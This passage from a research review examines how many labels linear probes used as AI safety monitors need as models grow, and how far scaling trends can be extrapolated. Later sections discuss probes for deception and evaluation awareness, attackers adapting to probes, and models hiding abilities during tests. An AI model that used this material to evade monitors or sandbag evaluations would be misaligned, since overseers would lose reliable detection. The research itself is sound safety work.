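All three properties need few examples when each probe trains on examples of the matching kind. With synthetic mixtures, instruction-following needs about 9.8 times as many examples as the other two properties. Training each probe on the matching kind reduces this ratio to 1.6, so the other factor of about 6 comes from examples that do not help across kinds. With real examples, the ratio is 4.3, and the same calculation attributes a factor of 2.6 to examples that do not help across kinds.

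The number of labels needed depends on how broadly one defines the property. "Follows the instruction" includes failures that have little in common in the text, so a probe for it is closer to several probes in one. Poor coverage in the training data may also be one reason Truth, which tests probes on new types of fact, needs so many more labels than General harm.

Checkervarty suggests a way to estimate the cost of poor coverage in advance. A team sorts its examples into $K$ kinds, trains a probe on one kind and measures its AUROC, $T$, on the others. The number of mixed examples that do the work of one matching example is then roughly

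$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

$R$ is 1 when the kinds cover each other perfectly ($T = 1$) and $K$ when they do not help each other at all ($T = 0.5$). For the real instruction-following examples, $K = 6$ and $T = 0.59$, so the formula gives $R = 5.1$. Multiplying by the 17 matching examples gives 87, close to the measured 75. The formula came within a factor of two of the measured $R$ on 12 of the 14 datasets with real examples and on 8 of the 13 with synthetic ones.

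The instructions for writing synthetic data also mattered. Checkervarty gave the writing models either a general description of the property or a detailed one that also listed the kinds of conversation in the test data. For high-stakes situations, 80 conversations written from the detailed instructions trained a better probe than 590 written from the general ones, whichever model wrote them. For harmful replies, the detail made little difference. The detailed instructions mostly raised the AUROC that a probe eventually reached and had almost no effect on how many examples it needed for half of the gain. A real team may not know enough about its future traffic to write instructions this detailed.

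Model size seems to matter little in Checkervarty's study, where the choice of model accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in the number of examples needed to reach half of the gain. Under Wu and Wei's square-root rule, the 27B model should need about a fifth as many examples as the 1B model, which would be a large effect compared with the 7.5-fold difference between properties. Differences between the four models' families may have hidden an effect of size. He also counted every value below 10 examples as 10, so any reduction below that on the easiest tasks would not appear in his results.

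He ran the coverage test only on the 27B model. Repeating it on small and large models of one family would show whether teams have to label fewer kinds for larger models. If larger models share directions across kinds, $R$ should fall towards 1 as models grow, and size should reduce labelling most for broad properties such as instruction-following.

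## How far the trend can be extrapolated

A safety team could use the size trend to plan a probe for a model it has not yet probed. Wu and Wei tested this kind of extrapolation by fitting their formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicting probe error on the larger ones. The formulas predict the error reached when labels are plentiful fairly well, even several sizes ahead. They are less accurate for the rest of the learning curve, which determines how many labels a probe needs.

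### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

In the main test, Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. They did this for both types of probe and all six tasks in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, the three families with at least four sizes. Two thirds of the 72 predictions were for Qwen2.5 models. With the most labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, and 97% were within 0.05. Predictions were better when the fit included more sizes. In Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 were within 0.02 with three sizes and 10 of 12 with six.

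Over whole learning curves, only 47% of 702 predictions were within 0.02. This lower figure is more relevant to label counts, because most targets lie on the part of the curve where the error is still falling.

Being within 0.02 is also a weak test when neighbouring models differ so little. On Truth, the all-layer probe's fitted floor falls by only 0.011 to 0.013 at each step from 7B to 72B, so predicting no change from one model to the next would come within 0.02 of the fitted floor every time. A useful formula has to do better than that. In Wu and Wei's comparison, the formula's predictions were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, and the no-change predictions were in 49%. The formula was closer in 49 of the 72 cases.

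Extrapolating to much larger models tests the trend better. The next table shows the results of using the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models to predict the four larger ones, for 11 combinations of probe and task with the most labels.

| Predicted model | Formula within 0.02 | No change from 3B within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

At 7B, the formula predicts no better than assuming no change, but from 14B upwards it predicts much better. Over the full learning curves of the 32B and 72B models, 39% of the formula's 214 predictions were within 0.02 of the measured value, compared with 9% when assuming no change. The 95% interval for this difference is 10 to 47 percentage points. The trend therefore holds over a 24-fold increase in size, although most of these predictions are off by more than 0.02.

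Wu and Wei tried a much simpler method, drawing a straight line on logarithmic axes through the errors of just the 1.5B and 3B models. For the 32B and 72B models, the line's predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 59% of cases with the most labels, close to the formula's 68%. Over whole curves, they were that accurate in 30% of cases. Most of the formula's predictive success seems to come from assuming that each doubling of model size lowers the error by a constant factor.

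The predictions tested on Truth are also not fully independent of the results. Wu and Wei fitted the constants without the larger models, but they chose the Hill function and the square root of model size from fits to all seven Qwen2.5 models on that task.

Predicting the effect of more labels was no easier. The formulas, fitted to Qwen2.5 results with up to 100,000 labels, predicted the error at a million labels to within 0.02 in 52% of cases for the all-layer probe and 76% for the last-token probe. One likely reason is that the fit treats the error at 100,000 labels as the minimum, although the all-layer probe on small models is still improving at that point.

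None of these tests directly measures the error in predicted label counts, and a prediction that passes can still be far off in labels. For the 72B model and a target error of 0.10 on Truth, the formula gives about 3,800 labels. The correct count would be about 7,300 if the predicted floor were 0.02 too low, or about 2,600 if it were 0.02 too high.

The tests also use AUROC, but a deployed monitor needs few false alarms. Wu and Wei refitted the formulas to the share of positive examples a probe misses when it wrongly flags 1% of negative ones. For the all-layer probe, the typical misfit ranged from 0.022 to 0.058 across tasks, compared with 0.024 to 0.036 for probe error. They did not test whether the refitted formulas predict results for larger models.

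### How uncertain the label exponent is

The rule that the half-way point falls with the square root of model size is a compromise between model families. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent freely for each family on Truth, it varied widely. The table also shows the fraction of the half-way point that would remain if a model were ten times as large.

| Family | Largest model ÷ smallest | Exponent, all-layer | Share left | Exponent, last-token | Share left |
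|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 147 | 0.51 | 31% | 0.80 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 | 12 | 0.64 | 23% | 1.48 | 3% |
| Gemma-4 | 6.1 | 0.16 | 69% | 0.50 | 32% |
| OLMo-3 | 4.4 | 0.27 | 54% | 0.58 | 26% |
| Ministral-3 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 78% | 1.40 | 4% |

With the all-layer probe, a half-way point of 1,000 labels could therefore fall to 780 or to 230. Ministral-3 has the lowest exponent with the all-layer probe and nearly the highest with the last-token probe, although both exponents come from the same three models. Its range of sizes is probably too narrow for a reliable estimate. The published interval for its all-layer exponent, 0.04 to 0.18, accounts only for the random choice of training examples, not for the small number of models.

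Letting the exponent vary barely improved the predictions for larger models. In five of six tests, the free exponent and the square root put the same share of predictions within 0.02. This is weak support for the square root, because the choice of exponent makes little difference over a single doubling of model size. One doubling reduces the half-way point to 93% of its value with an exponent of 0.11 and to 64% with an exponent of 0.64. The difference is much larger over a tenfold increase.

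Wu and Wei tested how wide a range of model sizes a fit needs by refitting their formulas to every run of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models. They report the range of the floor's exponent, which is separate from the label exponent in the table above. With two sizes, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so doubling the model size could appear to raise the floor by 6% or lower it by a third. With three sizes it ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, and with four from 0.17 to 0.25, close to the 0.22 for all seven. In a run of four, the largest model is 10 to 15 times the size of the smallest.

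The constant $B$, which sets the half-way point of a model with one billion parameters, was also stable when fitted to four sizes, with every value within 16% of the full fit. But these fits assumed the square root, so they do not show how wide a range is needed to estimate the label exponent.

If the label exponent also needs at least a tenfold range, only Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 qualify. Both have label exponents above one half on Truth with either probe, which suggests that the square root does not overstate the saving there. But on the other five tasks, Qwen2.5's exponent with the all-layer probe is below one half.

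### More labels or a larger model

A team that has not reached its target error can collect more labels or move to a larger model. Wu and Wei's formulas identified the cheaper option in 33 of 45 cases, more often than either of two other scaling laws.

They also tried two rules that use only the current model's results. The first was to fit a curve to the model's errors and add labels if the curve reached the target, which was right in 18 cases. The second was to switch to the larger model once extra labels had almost stopped helping, which was right in 26. The formulas were right in only seven more cases than the second rule, and the cases share models and tasks, so the formulas' advantage over simple judgement is uncertain.

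The result also depends on counting only computation, measured as parameters times labels. Under the square-root rule, the labels needed to cover a given share of the distance to the floor are proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so computation is proportional to $N \times 1/\sqrt N = \sqrt N$. The larger model therefore needs more computation unless its lower floor makes a large difference, as it does when the target is close to the smaller model's floor.

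A price per label changes the choice. If each label costs $p$ and computation costs $c$ per label for every billion parameters, the total cost is

$$D\,(p + cN)$$

and the larger model is cheaper when

$$\frac{D_{\text{large}}}{D_{\text{small}}} < \frac{p + cN_{\text{small}}}{p + cN_{\text{large}}}$$

If labels are free, a model twice as large is cheaper only if it needs fewer than half as many labels. If labels account for nearly all of the cost, almost any reduction in the number of labels makes the larger model cheaper.

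On Policy violation with a target error of 0.15, for example, the 14B model needs 8,300 labels and the 32B model needs 5,400. The larger model therefore saves 2,900 labels, worth $290 at ten cents each. It needs more computation, since parameters times labels is about 177,000, compared with 123,000 for the smaller model, but the extra computation would take a few minutes on one modern GPU.

When labels are the main cost, a team hardly needs a formula to choose a model size. In Wu and Wei's measurements of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, the larger model needed fewer labels in 88 of the 99 comparisons where both models reached the target.

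In practice, though, the team may not be free to choose a model. A probe adds little compute because it reads activations that the deployed model already produces. To use a larger model, the team must either deploy it or run it as a separate monitor on all traffic, and the compute required grows with the number of requests, not the number of labels.

### Models above 72 billion parameters

No study discussed here compares how many labels a probe needs across models larger than 72 billion parameters. Up to that size, the error shows no sign of levelling off. When Wu and Wei fitted formulas with a constant for error that neither larger models nor more labels can remove, the best-fitting constant was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on the sixth, Policy violation.

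The fall must slow down eventually. For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula for General harm gives an error floor of 0.003, and measuring an error that low would require fewer than 0.3% of the test labels to be wrong. According to Wu and Wei, earlier studies of image models by Zhai and colleagues and by Abnar and colleagues found that accuracy with few labels levels off as models improve.

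A larger model may also be from a newer generation, which can matter as much as its size. Last-token probes on Qwen1.5 models, which are older than the five main families, had errors of 0.14 to 0.29 on Truth, higher than for similarly sized models in any other family. A trend fitted to an older family could therefore overstate how many labels a new model needs.

Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, so they have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for each token. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on five such models, two of which can be compared with ordinary (dense) models from the same family. The table shows errors on Truth with a million labels.

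| Model | Total and active parameters | Measured error | Predicted from total | Predicted from active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 34.7B and 3B | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-4 26B-A4B | 25.8B and 4B | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 |

Based on the trends for their families, the first model has the same error as a dense model with about 13 billion parameters, and the second has the same error as one with about 15 billion. So mixture-of-experts models seem easier to probe than their active size suggests, but harder than their total size does. The Qwen3.5 estimate is less certain because the largest dense model in that fit has only 9 billion parameters. Wu and Wei report errors for these models only at a million labels, so it is unknown whether total or active size better predicts the half-way point.

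### Models trained after pretraining

Companies mostly deploy post-trained models, which have had further training to act as assistants. The size trend also holds after this training in the one family where Wu and Wei could check it. They trained last-token probes for Truth on the assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, with up to 100,000 labels. The floor's exponent was 0.30, close to the 0.27 for the base models at the same label count. Predictions for the next size up were within 0.02 of the measured values in all four cases with the most labels, and in 24 of 32 cases across the whole curves. Assuming no change from one size to the next was that accurate in 2 of the 4 cases and 13 of the 32.

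However, the constants changed a lot. The fitted half-way point for a model with one billion parameters fell from 281 labels to 16. The table shows how many labels are needed, according to the fitted curves, to cover 90% of the distance from chance to the floor.

| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6,700 | 810 |
| 72B | 970 | 120 |

By this measure, assistant training reduces the number of labels needed about eightfold, slightly more than increasing model size from 1.5B to 72B does. For all seven assistant models, the fitted half-way point is below 32 labels, the smallest number tested, so its exact value depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Formulas fitted to the base models overestimated the error of the assistant versions at every size and label count, by 0.084 on average. Results on base models alone are therefore not enough to plan a probe for a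 deployed model.

Results from other families are less complete. In OLMo-3, post-training lowered the error at every label count, for example from 0.15 to about 0.10 for the 32B model with 1,000 labels. With a million labels, the assistant versions of Qwen3.5-27B and its successor Qwen3.6-27B had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 predicted for a base model of that size. That prediction is again an extrapolation, because the largest model in the fit was 9B. Wu and Wei tested post-trained models only on the Truth task, and not with the all-layer probe.

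Post-training may also make labels less reusable. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred much better between factual statements and sycophantic lies in base models than in chat models. So a chat model may need fewer labels for one kind of falsehood but separate labels for another.

### Text unlike the training examples

A deployed probe is applied to texts unlike its training examples. Of Wu and Wei's datasets, only Truth and Sycophancy use different types of facts for training and testing. On the other tasks, the test examples are new texts of the same kind as the training examples, so a large model's low label count applies to texts of that kind.

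Kramár and colleagues found that the main difficulty with probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash was getting them to work on inputs unlike their training data. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and training on long prompts was more than ten times as expensive. New probe designs solved much of the length problem, but probes also needed varied training data to work well across different kinds of input, and attackers who adapted to the probes still often succeeded. The study suggests that probes can be useful on a large commercial model, but it does not show whether larger models make the problem easier, because it does not compare model sizes.

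Studies that do compare sizes disagree. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes carried over to none of six new topics on Llama 2 7B, four on Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five on Llama 3.1 70B, and all six on the 70B assistant version. The newer 8B model matched the older 13B one, so the trend reflects better models as well as larger ones. In its test on combined statements, the paper also counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Li and Kim's grammar probes likewise transferred to new kinds of error much more often in large models.

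*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a different result for probes that estimate how well a writer knows a language. Larger models generally gave more accurate estimates on familiar collections of texts. On unfamiliar collections, performance fell by 38%, and different models had the best average probe at different layers, with no regular pattern.

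Kumar concludes from his deception probes that different types of deception become more separate as models grow, but his results support this less clearly than he suggests. The average AUROC over the six combinations of different training and test types was 0.53 at 1B, 0.55 at 4B, 0.58 at 12B and 0.42 at 27B, so only the largest model stands out. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the test type did not help at 12B or 27B, so a poor choice of layer does not explain why they failed to transfer between types.

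Varied training data may help more than a larger model, though the evidence on this is also divided. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that training on a mixture of tasks did not produce a probe that worked across them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports high performance across all its domains after training on all of them, and a similar pattern of transfer on an 8B Llama model, so model size alone probably does not explain the disagreement. The tasks also differ, as many of those in the first paper require reasoning as well as factual recall.

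High accuracy on familiar examples does little to rule out these failures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 on. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated versions of those statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones. Probes on middle layers did not have this problem. A learning curve for the simple statements would have shown that few labels were enough at layer 4, and a team would have discovered the mistake only by testing on negations.

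### Labels that people cannot verify

All the label counts above apply only if someone can tell which examples are positive. As models become more capable, people may be unable to check whether an answer is correct or a plan is harmful.

Random mistakes by labellers would increase the number of labels a probe needs without much changing how that number varies with model size. In the Gaussian example from the theory of linear classifiers, swapping a share $\eta$ of the training labels at random shrinks the difference between the class averages by a factor of $1-2\eta$. When labels are few, each one is then as useful as $(1-2\eta)^2$ correct labels. A probe on a model of any size therefore needs about 1.6 times as many labels if 10% are wrong, and four times as many if 25% are wrong.

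Consistent mistakes are worse because they do not average out. If labellers mark every popular misconception as true, a probe that detects what people believe fits the labels better than one that detects the truth, and adding more labels of this kind reinforces the error. A larger model may represent both properties clearly, which could make the wrong one as easy to learn as the right one. No study discussed here has measured how this problem changes with model size.

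One possible solution is to train the probe on easy examples that people can check and then use it on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that easy examples worked surprisingly well when the 70B Llama 2 model was given them in its prompt. On reasoning problems, though, accuracy on hard questions fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the questions grew. The paper also tested linear probes, but its hard questions had known answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about questions that nobody can check.

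Models can also write the missing positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write extra spam emails based on 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With 10 or 20 times as many, performance fell, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. People who reviewed the generated emails found that some were very similar to each other. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that this check would be hard to make if a misaligned superintelligence were the only source of examples of its own misbehaviour.

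### Behaviours that change with model size

Wu and Wei's tasks use the same texts for every model. Even in Sycophancy, the assistant's agreement is scripted. A probe for a model's own behaviour is a harder case, because the behaviour may take a different form in larger models or not occur in small ones.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, follows a power law in model size, with only minor differences between families. Manek (2026) disputes this in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, noting that the earlier study typically covered only one or two sizes per family. He used 203 pairs of prompts to find a direction in each model's activations and tested it on 400 prompts from another dataset.

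| Family | AUROC, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B, 3B) | 0.873, 0.694 |

None of the families improves steadily, and in two of them the AUROC falls with size. With 400 test prompts, each value has a standard error of about 0.025, so chance could explain the small difference between 14B and 32B but probably not the fall from 3B to 7B. The 7B Qwen2.5 model was also unusually weak in Wu and Wei's tests on Truth and Jailbreak.

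Manek's method may account for some of the irregularity. He took the direction from activations at the answer token but scored each test prompt by averaging over all its tokens. He also reports the best layer for each model, which for the 14B model was the first of 48. His probe reads that layer before the model has combined information from different tokens, so it can detect little more than which words a prompt contains. Its AUROC of 0.754 is therefore weak evidence of what the model has recognised. The results cast doubt on a universal power law, but they do not establish that larger models are harder to probe.

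Some signals may be missing from small models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to recognise deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was no better than chance on 1.5B models, 70% to 80% on models above 7B, and over 90% on versions trained to reason. Kumar's probes, in contrast, were almost perfect on a 1B model, probably because they could detect the instruction to deceive. Whether a probe can detect deception in a small model therefore depends heavily on how deception is defined.

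Wu and Wei's prediction method would not work for a sharp change like the one Boxo and colleagues found. The method needs at least three smaller models on which the probe already does better than chance, and a team with only 1.5B models would have had no trend to extend. The same problem would arise with a behaviour that first appears in the largest models, such as deliberately hiding an ability during a test. Smaller models would provide no positive examples or learning curve from which to estimate how many labels the probe needs.
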